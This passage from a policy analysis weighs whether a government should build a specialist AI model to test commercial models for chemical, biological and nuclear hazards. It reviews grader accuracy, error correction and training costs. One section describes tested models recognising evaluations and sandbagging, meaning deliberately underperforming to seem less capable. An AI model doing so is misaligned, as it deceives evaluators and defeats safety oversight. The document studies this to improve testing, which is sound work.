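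The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic hasn't given a detection rate or a false-positive rate for real traffic, so the only figures available come from tests on easier cases than the ones users produce.

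This is good evidence that a government can use restricted knowledge without building a model around it. It is weaker evidence about testing, because the classifier is designed to identify what a conversation is about, not whether Claude's answers were right. A candidate model that confidently gave useless advice about weapons could trigger it as easily as one that gave excellent advice. This hardly matters to a developer that wants to block misuse, but a tester has to tell the two apart to know how dangerous the candidate is. A classifier could pick out the transcripts a specialist should review, but someone would still have to grade the answers.

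Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it, and it sees the partnership as an example for other areas of national security. The approach would probably be harder to apply to biology. Few people outside governments have a professional reason to discuss the details of nuclear weapon design, while thousands of laboratories grow viruses for ordinary research. Sehwag's example for DualChem was a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process that can make either a good material or a bad one. A conversation about the process may contain no sign of which one the user wants, in which case a list of indicators would not help.

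### Whether a model would do better

The table compares the four alternatives with the expert evaluator model. The cost entries are judgements about where the money would go, because the tools' developers haven't published comparable prices.

| Approach | What it reveals | Main cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared specialists | Only the findings they report, if the candidate runs on government computers | Scarce people and secure rooms | Slow; NNSA's red-teaming took a year |
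| Secret question set | The questions, to whoever runs the candidate | Writing questions and replacing them as they leak or become too easy | Slow to write, quick to run |
| Standard suite for all developers | Every question, to every developer | Writing the tests once and updating them | Quickest; developers can run it during training |
| Developer's classifier | The risk indicators, to the developer | Specialists' time to write indicators and check labels | Slow to build, then works in real time |
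| Expert evaluator model | Its questions and follow-ups, to whoever runs the candidate | Training, updating and guarding the model | Slow to build, then quick to run |

No single alternative does everything that the expert evaluator model is supposed to do, but a combination might. The government could write a secret question set, run it on its own computers and have an ordinary commercial model grade the answers using a marking scheme written by specialists with security clearances. The specialists would then read only the answers that the scheme didn't cover.

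How well this works depends on how many answers the marking scheme leaves for specialists to read. Suppose a test produces 10,000 answers, as many as Casagrande's team collected. If the scheme settles 95% of them, specialists have to read 500. At ten minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, or roughly a week for two people. If the scheme settles only half, they have to read 5,000, which would take five people about a month. That is still possible for an important model, but not for every update of every model.

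Longer tasks change the result. When a candidate works as an agent, using software tools for hours, a specialist may need two hours to judge the transcript. Five hundred transcripts would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's time. Combining a commercial grader with specialists has another weakness, because the grader has to detect when an answer falls outside the marking scheme. If it marks a correct but unexpected answer as wrong, no specialist will see it. Specialists could check a random sample of the settled answers, but a sample will usually miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

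Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for short questions and more plausible for long agent tasks, where the answers are hard to predict and slow to read. A government could cheaply find out which case applies to it by running one existing test with cleared specialists, counting the answers that could not be graded from the marking scheme, and timing the specialists as they judged those answers. If there are few such answers, the government has little reason to train a model on restricted knowledge.

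### What the US government does now

The 2024 memorandum nearly ordered the conditions in which an expert evaluator model might be useful. It called for CAISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, to lead voluntary unclassified tests of advanced models before release, covering biological and chemical risks among others. Agencies with the relevant expertise would add classified tests.

Testing AI models for nuclear risks was further along than testing them for chemical and biological risks. The memorandum gave NNSA 120 days to seek the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified threat information where relevant. Initial results on a model were due within 30 days of NNSA receiving it at a suitable classification level. To prepare for chemical and biological testing, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days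 to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, and the Department of Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the necessary experts and facilities. Those two deadlines fell in May and July 2025, after President Trump had taken office.

The roadmap was also supposed to cover how to keep others from mistaking the evaluations for work on offensive weapons. An expert evaluator model would make that mistake more likely. A government can easily explain why specialists are questioning a commercial product, but a secret government system that can solve weapons-related problems looks much more like a weapons programme.

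On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House blamed the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint is about chemical or biological testing, but rescinding the memorandum also cancelled its order for classified evaluations. The new memorandum doesn't mention the roadmap or the pilot project, so it doesn't show whether the agencies completed them.

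The public text of the new memorandum orders no chemical or biological tests of commercial models. It calls for defence and intelligence officials to provide standard methods for testing AI systems in national security use, which mainly concerns whether the government's own systems work. It also allows agencies to customise or develop AI technologies when commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs, so an expert evaluator model wouldn't conflict with the policy. A classified annex was due within 90 days, by early September, and could contain orders that the public text doesn't.

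CAISI has continued to test models under voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't distort the results.

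These agreements provide much of what the combined approach would need. They allow tests in classified environments, and specialists from across government can take part in the evaluations. The specialists give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. In its announcement, CAISI doesn't say how many of the 40 evaluations covered chemistry or biology, how many were classified, or who graded the answers.

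CAISI is fragile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The government has renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That budget has to cover cyber tests and the rest of CAISI's work, so spending on a specialist model would leave less to pay the people who would otherwise do the testing.

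### The classified cyber tests

The nearest official precedent for a secret government test of commercial models is in cybersecurity. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Ropes & Gray's legal summary, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), says the review includes classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency (NSA). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says these benchmarks measure advanced cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to any model above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners.

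The White House finalised the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August but hadn't published it as of a September report by CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part.

Semafor columnist Reed partly defended the secrecy of the reviews in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He conceded that secret tests for medicines or cars would not inspire confidence. But he thought the real value of the reviews was advance notice of what new models could do, which a government might reasonably keep to itself. That defence fits an expert evaluator model whose results only officials see, but it is much less persuasive if the results decide whether a company can sell its product.

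No known public report says that the government had extended these benchmarks to biology or chemistry by December 2026. Since the framework is confidential, the government could have done so without announcing it. Extending them would also be difficult, because biological results are harder to check than cyber ones. A cyber test can often be scored automatically, because the candidate either breaks into a practice system or fails to. A biological plan can't be scored this way without laboratory work that nobody should do for this purpose, so somebody has to judge whether it would succeed. The case for an expert grader is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, the one field where the US government is known to have ordered classified benchmarks for this review.

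### What the UK does

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, and TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that the institute will receive another £120 million. In May 2024 the institute reported that several language models had answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its researchers have since also worked on biological models, including in Maiwald and colleagues' study of filtered protein models.

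In October 2026 the UK government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million, largely in computing, credits and access to their models. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. That initial work doesn't include testing commercial models for hazards, but a lab with biologists, AI engineers and access to advanced models would be an obvious place to build an expert evaluator model if the government wanted one.

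None of these programmes is known to use an expert evaluator model. The closest the official documents come is the 2024 memorandum, which directed NNSA to create automated evaluations for nuclear and radiological risks and update them regularly. It didn't specify whether a model would write the questions or grade the answers, and a fixed list of questions with an answer key would have met the requirement.

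## How far the model's verdicts could be trusted

Officials can rely on an automated test only if the grader's marks are close to those experts would give. Premise 3 is that an expert evaluator model could meet this standard. No such model appears to exist yet, so the evidence comes from ordinary commercial models that researchers have used as graders, mostly in related fields.

### How well AI graders agree with experts

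Few published studies compare an AI grader with experts on open-ended answers about chemical or biological hazards. The most direct comparison is in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 responses for harmfulness and 50 longer transcripts for how safely the model had behaved. They didn't know which model had produced each item or how the AI grader had scored it.

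The grader put the items in roughly the same order as the specialists did, but its harm scores averaged 18.4 points higher than theirs and its safety scores 23.8 points higher. Overstating harm is the more cautious mistake, and the grader's harm scores were closest to the specialists' on the most harmful responses. Overstating safety is worse, and that gap was widest for the transcripts the specialists considered most unsafe. Because this error grows with the danger, it distorts the scores testers care about most and is harder to correct than a constant error, which they could subtract from every score.

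Developers have published less about their own graders. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long-form questions about biological threats, with marking schemes that the company designed with Gryphon Scientific. An earlier OpenAI model graded the answers. OpenAI checked the grader's agreement with one trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the marking scheme in response, but the card gives no figure for how often the two agreed. For full credit under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard, a developer has to report how many people checked the grader, their qualifications and a statistic for the agreement, or explain why nobody checked.

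Sometimes readers can't even tell what the grader was marking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives the example of a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, mentioned in the report on Claude Opus 4. Without a sample question, an outsider can't judge whether the set tests recall of facts or something harder.

Chemistry and medicine offer more evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two researchers with chemistry expertise marked 60 samples of AI reasoning about experiments. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and found that AI graders often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, although agreement varied substantially between tasks. The largest single check, in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), used HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians have marked tens of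 thousands of answers. It compared GPT-4.1 with 6,200 of those marks. GPT-4.1's F1 score was 0.707, where perfect agreement is 1 and coin-flipping gets about 0.5. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, includes a smaller check that also shows how well the physicians agreed with each other.

| Study | What people marked | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
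| *FUSE*, harm | 50 responses, 3 experts | 0.627 (rank correlation) | 0.853 (intraclass correlation) |
| *FUSE*, safety | 50 transcripts, 3 experts | 0.777 (rank correlation) | 0.912 (intraclass correlation) |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | 60 samples, 2 experts | 0.590 and 0.723 (rank correlation) | 0.651 (rank correlation) |
| *JHealthBench-L*, English check | 52 cases, 852 physician marks | 0.667 to 0.674 (F1) | 0.728 (F1) |

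All these measures equal 1 for perfect agreement, but scores on different types of measure can't be compared. In chemistry and medicine, the graders agreed with experts nearly as well as the experts agreed among themselves. This is a modest achievement, because the experts often disagreed. On 911 items in the Japanese study, the agreement between two physicians had an F1 of only 0.756. After the researchers settled the disagreements, the final marks matched each physician better than the physicians had matched each other, with F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898. A panel that resolves its differences is therefore a better standard for a grader than a single expert, such as the one OpenAI used.

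Agreement improves when testers average many marks, because individual errors partly cancel out. For *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests models on tasks such as repairing laboratory protocols, pairs of biologists re-marked 30% of the responses, and their average scores were within two percentage points of the AI grader's. In the chemistry study, the correlation between the two researchers' scores rose to 0.940 when the scores were averaged for each model, and the grader's correlation with the researchers was nearly as high. A tester needs averages to rank candidates, but they are much less useful for finding the one answer that would get an attacker past an obstacle.

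Graders also do better when they have a reliable reference to compare an answer with. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), a biology benchmark, the grader received the correct answer along with the candidate's, and it passed a statistical test of whether it could stand in for three human experts. When Claude Mythos 5.1 re-marked the DNA construct designs in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), it matched the published pass-or-fail results in 99.3% of attempts at tasks with experimental records, but in only 84.4% of attempts at the other tasks.

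The same grader declined to mark 63 of the 450 attempts, or 14%, under its own safety policy. This complicates the cheaper plan, in which a commercial model grades the answers and specialists read the rest. A grader is likely to decline the answers that look most dangerous, so the government would need a grader without the usual safeguards, either its own or one from a developer.

### What an error rate does to a verdict

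A correlation doesn't show how many dangerous answers a grader would miss. Testers also need the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of hazardous answers it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless answers it passes. Suppose a candidate gives 1,000 answers, 2% of which are hazardous, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
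| Truly hazardous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The grader correctly classifies 949 of the 1,000 answers, but nearly three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. An official who counted every flagged answer as hazardous would report a hazard rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists devised in the 1970s for screening tests:

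true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, which is the correct 2%. But the verdict depends on how carefully somebody measured the grader's error rates. If the testers think its specificity is 96% instead of 95%, the same 67 flags give 0.027 / 0.86, or about 3.1%, so an error of one percentage point raises the estimated hazard by more than half. If they think it is 93%, the formula gives a negative number.

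To measure it, experts mark a set of answers that the grader has also marked. Lee and colleagues show how the size of that set affects the result. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

In this formula, *p* is the flagged rate among *n* test answers and *θ* is the corrected rate. The specificity *q*₀ is estimated from *m*₀ answers that experts have labelled harmless, and the sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ answers they have labelled hazardous. With 200 harmless and 20 hazardous answers, the 95% range for the true rate in the example runs from zero to about 6%. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from the specificity term, because nearly all the answers are harmless and even a small error rate on them produces many false flags.

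Experts would have to mark about 1,800 harmless answers to measure the grader's specificity to within one percentage point. That is more answers than the test contains, so they could mark the whole test themselves instead of using the grader. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people pick the better of two answers. For all seven graders they tried, the same amount of human marking gave a more precise result when people marked the test answers directly. On a second benchmark, using a grader gave the more precise result.

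The effort would be worthwhile if testers could measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for every candidate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing them can make a comparison less accurate. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from a general benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points.

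The correction failed because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader that is guessing, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A better grader would make smaller errors, and the same method did less damage in mathematics, where the grader's accuracy differed less between the two models. Still, a government couldn't assume that error rates measured on last year's candidates apply to this year's. It would need new expert marks for each important candidate, at least until it had shown that the rates were stable.

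### When the candidate knows more than the evaluator

These calculations assume that experts can tell which answers are hazardous. That becomes harder once candidates outscore the experts, as the one SecureBio tested did. An evaluator might then understate the danger by marking a correct but unfamiliar method as wrong, or overstate it by failing to spot a mistake in a confident answer.

Some evidence suggests that AI graders are too generous. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), AI models graded work from a bioinformatics course that human teaching assistants had also graded. The models showed little bias on easy questions, but most were significantly more generous than the assistants on difficult ones. *SciHazard* (2026) argues that existing AI graders lack expertise in specialised scientific fields and fall back on superficial features of the wording. This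 criticism is not disinterested, because the paper presents its own grader, which looks up information as it marks, as an improvement. The criticism does support giving an evaluator expert knowledge, though letting it look things up might be enough.

The usual remedy is to have experts check some of the marks. In the example, a specialist who spent ten minutes on each of the 67 flagged answers could dismiss the 49 false alarms in about 11 hours. The two missed answers are harder to find because they are among the 933 that the grader passed. A random sample of 100 of those has about a one in five chance of including at least one missed answer.

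Such checks also take many people. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, researchers recruited 46 technical experts and 32 specialists in how terrorists and criminals operate. Only 12 of the technical experts covered biology, and another 12 covered chemistry.

Two US firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, went further and left all the marking to people. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, describe a trial of the firms' 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats. They say that open-ended, long-form prompts like theirs rule out automated marking. OpenAI's grader shows that a model can at least attempt it, but a check against one expert is weak evidence that the marks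 were right. In the firms' trial, 15 experts each rated between 200 and 400 of the 942 answers on scales that included accuracy, completeness and danger to the public, so each answer received roughly three to six ratings.

The team discarded any expert's score that was far from the median for an answer. This moved the medians by less than 2% in the trial, but the same rule could be a serious mistake in a test that uses restricted knowledge. If only one of five specialists knows that an answer solves a problem that a real group once failed to solve, her score will be the outlier. Ackerman and colleagues mention a slower alternative, in which experts revise their scores over several rounds until they converge. That would help only if the specialist were allowed to tell the others what she knew.

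Experts can catch an evaluator's mistakes only when they know enough to recognize them. If a tested model proposes something that neither the evaluator nor any available specialist can assess, the correct verdict is "unknown", and officials would need a policy for handling such cases.

### When graders make the same mistakes

A government would probably build its evaluator from an existing language model, trained on much of the same public text as the models it tests. If that text contains an error, both the evaluator and the tested model may repeat it, and the evaluator will then mark the wrong answer as correct. Li and colleagues list shared failures of this kind among the risks of using AI graders in medicine.

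AI models resemble each other when they write about biology. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts assessed papers about microbes and cancer. The models agreed with each other more than with the experts, and more than the experts agreed among themselves. Shared training data may be one reason. Another may be that the models wrote longer answers than the experts, which left more room for overlap. The models' greater agreement disappeared on multiple-choice questions and rating scales.

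A grader may also favour its own answers. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, used an OpenAI model as its grader, and the researchers re-marked 20 tasks with Claude Opus 5. Every candidate scored higher under the second grader, by 0.057 on average on a scale where the best candidate scored 0.550. Claude Opus 5's own score rose most, by 0.106. This may reflect self-preference, or it may reflect Claude Opus 5's strong performance, since higher-scoring candidates generally gained more and it already ranked first under the original grader. *SecRespond* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, used graders from three developers and found that none noticeably favoured its own family of models. The graders also agreed closely with a human expert.

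Testers could catch more hazardous answers by using several graders, but only if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose a second grader has the same error rates as the one in the example, and testers flag an answer if either grader does. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 1% of the hazardous answers, but it also flags about 96 harmless ones, up from 49 with one grader. If both graders miss the same hazardous answers, adding the second doesn't catch any more of them.

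Graders from different developers are less likely to make the same mistakes, and testers can measure how often they do by using answers that experts have marked. But commercial graders, however many were used, would not recognise a hazard that only classified information reveals. To check the expert evaluator model on those hazards, the government would have to build a second one. Both would probably be trained on the same classified files, so they might still share errors.

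### When the candidate holds back

The expert model can mark every answer correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the tested model performs below its real ability. The most common reason is refusal, which is easy to see. The tested model might also detect that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user. The most worrying possibility is *sandbagging*, in which the model deliberately gives poor answers to appear less capable.

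Suppose a candidate gives useful answers to 50% of an ordinary user's questions, but to only 10% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test conversations, its score will be:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%

The true figure for users is almost twice as high. Correcting for the grader's errors can't fix this underestimate, because the grader correctly graded the answers it was given.

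An expert evaluator model can present each problem as a different user's ordinary request, with irrelevant details and follow-up questions. This may make the test harder to recognise than a fixed list of problems. But an evaluator that holds thousands of conversations could develop a recognisable style.

To find out a candidate's full abilities, testers compare different versions of it. OpenAI tested versions of its gpt-oss models that it had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, with and without further *fine-tuning* (extra training on specialised data) of the kind an attacker might use. If a version trained not to refuse scores far above the ordinary one, refusals probably account for much of the gap. When OpenAI compared its models with other companies' models, the rival models had no web browsing and no such fine-tuning, so a difference in scores could have come from the set-up.

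A large gain after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the extra training may have taught the candidate something new instead of revealing what it could already do. Training on a small amount of harmless material makes it more likely that the ability was already there, but doesn't prove it. A small gain doesn't prove that the candidate wasn't holding back either. All the versions descend from the same original model, and a tendency to hold back could survive in every one of them, so their results could match and all be wrong.

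### Whether a high score predicts harm

Even if a candidate model did its best and was scored accurately, the score measures only its answers. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, point out that, to their knowledge, nobody who writes these tests has planned or carried out a biological attack. Test writers have to reason from past cases, and attackers may think of routes that they didn't. An average score can also understate the risk if a model fails three-quarters of the questions but its correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one task.

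The firms' trial shows how much a verdict depends on what testers decide to count. The table gives the share of the model's answers that reached each of the team's two thresholds, which were set on scales from 0 to 10.

| What counts | Scores of 6 or more | Scores of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy, completeness and danger together | 10.0% | 1.0% |

An official could use the same expert ratings to report that 88% of the answers crossed the threshold or that 1% did. The team preferred combined measures and gave the model an overall grade between A− and B+, although it would have received an F on accuracy alone. The team chose the prompts because ordinary web searches couldn't easily answer them, so a good answer suggests some uplift, but this is an inference from written answers that nobody tried to use.

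Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people could do in a real laboratory. This was the Active Site experiment whose transcripts SecureBio and RAND later analysed. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet. In the other, 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

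The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times as likely, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

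The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It didn't include experienced biologists, who might get more out of the models, and current models are considerably stronger than the ones it tested.

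Language models help novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. An expert evaluator model would measure roughly what the models can do alone, which seems to be the highest of these figures and the furthest from the laboratory results.

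Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because novices don't know which questions to ask or don't notice when an answer is wrong, and because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models' incorrect advice included wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. A good grader would catch those errors in a transcript, but the transcript wouldn't show whether the person had contaminated the cells.

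Researchers could use the trial's records to test an evaluator before anyone relied on it. The evaluator would score the advice that each participant in the AI group received, without access to their results, and researchers would then check whether the scores predicted who succeeded. About 53 of the 77 participants grew the cells, which is enough for a rough check, but the four who completed all the core tasks are too few. How much participants used the models didn't predict success at growing cells, so it makes sense to check the quality of the advice next. If the scores couldn't predict even who grew the cells, officials would have little reason to treat a high score as a forecast of harm.

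## Building the model and keeping it current

Premise 4 is that a government can build an expert evaluator model and keep it current. The government could train a model from scratch, fine-tune one whose weights a company has made public, or host a commercial model with reduced refusals in its own facility. Building the model looks feasible, because US nuclear weapons laboratories have already trained public-weight models further and hosted a commercial one, though for other purposes. Keeping it current looks harder, because commercial models keep improving while the government prepares its own.

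### What each route would take

Training a model from scratch costs the most. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a public-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. These figures can be converted into dollars using the rate that Maiwald and colleagues applied to their own, much smaller models. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its peak speed, which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour.

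At that rate, training a model like Kimi K2.5 would take about 4.8 million chip-hours and cost $19 million. Training one like GPT-5 would take about 55 million chip-hours and cost $220 million. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, has 2,560 Nvidia chips of the same generation. It would take about 11 weeks to do the smaller job and nearly two and a half years to do the larger one. Even without failed experiments, data and salaries, which these figures exclude, the smaller job would cost almost twice CAISI's reported annual budget of $10 million. Most of the money would be spent on teaching the model general language and reasoning skills, which public-weight models already have.

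Fine-tuning needs far less computing. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

A billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, would fill several thousand textbooks. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on that much specialist text would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 350 chip-hours, and cost about $1,400. The government could afford to repeat the run many times, so the main costs would be collecting the expert material and checking what the model had learned from it.

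That work takes specialists, and the US government already hires outsiders for some of it. In August 2025 it announced agreements with several contractors to write chemical and biological tests for AI models, under the title *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). The agreements last one year, with options for four more. Contractors who helped build an evaluator would need security clearances if its training data included restricted knowledge. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, recommend giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. That sum would have to cover all of CAISI's work, but it is closer to what a lasting programme would need to hire people.

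Each route also makes the government depend on companies in a different way. A developer can't withdraw public weights once officials have downloaded them, but Chinese companies make most of the strongest public-weight models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in spring 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American model with public weights, scored 140.8. US officials may not want to build a classified system on a Chinese model whose training they can't inspect, but avoiding Chinese models could mean starting with a weaker one.

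If a government hosted a commercial model, the developer would decide when to supply updates and on what terms. The developer would also be supplying the model used to test its own products and its competitors'. But officials wouldn't have to train a model. They could give it restricted documents during a test and erase the session afterwards, which would keep that information out of its weights.

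| | Train from the start | Fine-tune public weights | Host a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Trillions of words of general text, plus expert material | Expert material | None for training; documents supplied during tests |
| Computing power | Roughly 5 to 55 million chip-hours, then enough chips to run it | Hundreds or thousands of chip-hours, then enough chips to run it | Enough chips to run it |
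| Staff | A full AI development team and specialists | A small training team and specialists | Engineers, specialists and the developer's help |
| Dependence on companies | Mainly for chips | For each new base model | For access, updates and reduced refusals |

### A model trained at three laboratories

The nearest precedent for training on restricted data is Chandler, a prototype language model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories built together. NNSA paid for the work, which took about a year, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. Each laboratory has data that it can't easily share with the other two. Siva Rajamanickam, who led the project, said that commercial models often answer NNSA's specialised questions poorly, partly because they have never had access to this data.

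The laboratories used *federated learning*, a way of training one model on data that stays in several places. Each laboratory starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it on its own files. The copies drift apart as they learn different things. Software then collects the three sets of weights, averages them and sends the result back for another round. If the laboratories have equal amounts of data, the calculation for every weight is:

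new weight = (Sandia's + Los Alamos's + Livermore's) / 3

If training has moved one weight to 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52 at the three sites, they all begin the next round with the average, 0.46. The files never leave the laboratory that holds them. A chemical defence laboratory and a biodefence laboratory could use the same method to train one evaluator without pooling their records, but they would first have to agree on rules. Executives at the three nuclear laboratories had to sign a memorandum on managing data and transferring weights before the exchanges began.

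The method has matured since the prototype. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes unclassified trials in which the laboratories further trained Meta's Llama 3 models on recent research papers. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and each copy took up about 130 gigabytes. This strained the shared computers that combined the weights until the teams compressed the copies and sent them in pieces. In tests with a smaller model, training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 32. The laboratories have since moved the system to larger classified computers, including Livermore's El Capitan, and used it to train models on proprietary data from all three sites.

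This is strong evidence that a government can run this kind of training on classified computers, but much weaker evidence that the resulting models are any good, because the three laboratories' published results measure speed and not the quality of the answers. A model's weights can also reveal something about its training data, and Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated a way to measure such leaks in systems of this size. Nobody has reported using Chandler or its successors to test other models for chemical or biological hazards.

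The same paper describes another project, closer in subject, in which researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2, an older Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on public chemistry tasks. They divided the tasks among four Energy Department supercomputers, so that one might specialise in reactions and another in predicting molecular properties. Over eight rounds, the shared model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the correct text, fell from 1.39 to 0.37. If this is the usual average per token, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 25% (e⁻¹·³⁹) to about 69% (e⁻⁰·³⁷).

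The shared model also outperformed every model trained at a single site. This suggests that agencies with different chemistry records could build a better model together than any could alone. But a model used as an evaluator has to judge whether an unfamiliar plan would work, and a low loss on textbook-style tasks doesn't show that it can.

### OpenAI's model on a classified computer

Los Alamos offers the best precedent for hosting. In January 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install a reasoning model on Venado for researchers at the three nuclear laboratories. By 28 August, seven months later, OpenAI's o3 was running there on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI had released o3 to the public a little over four months before that date and had already followed it with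 GPT-5.

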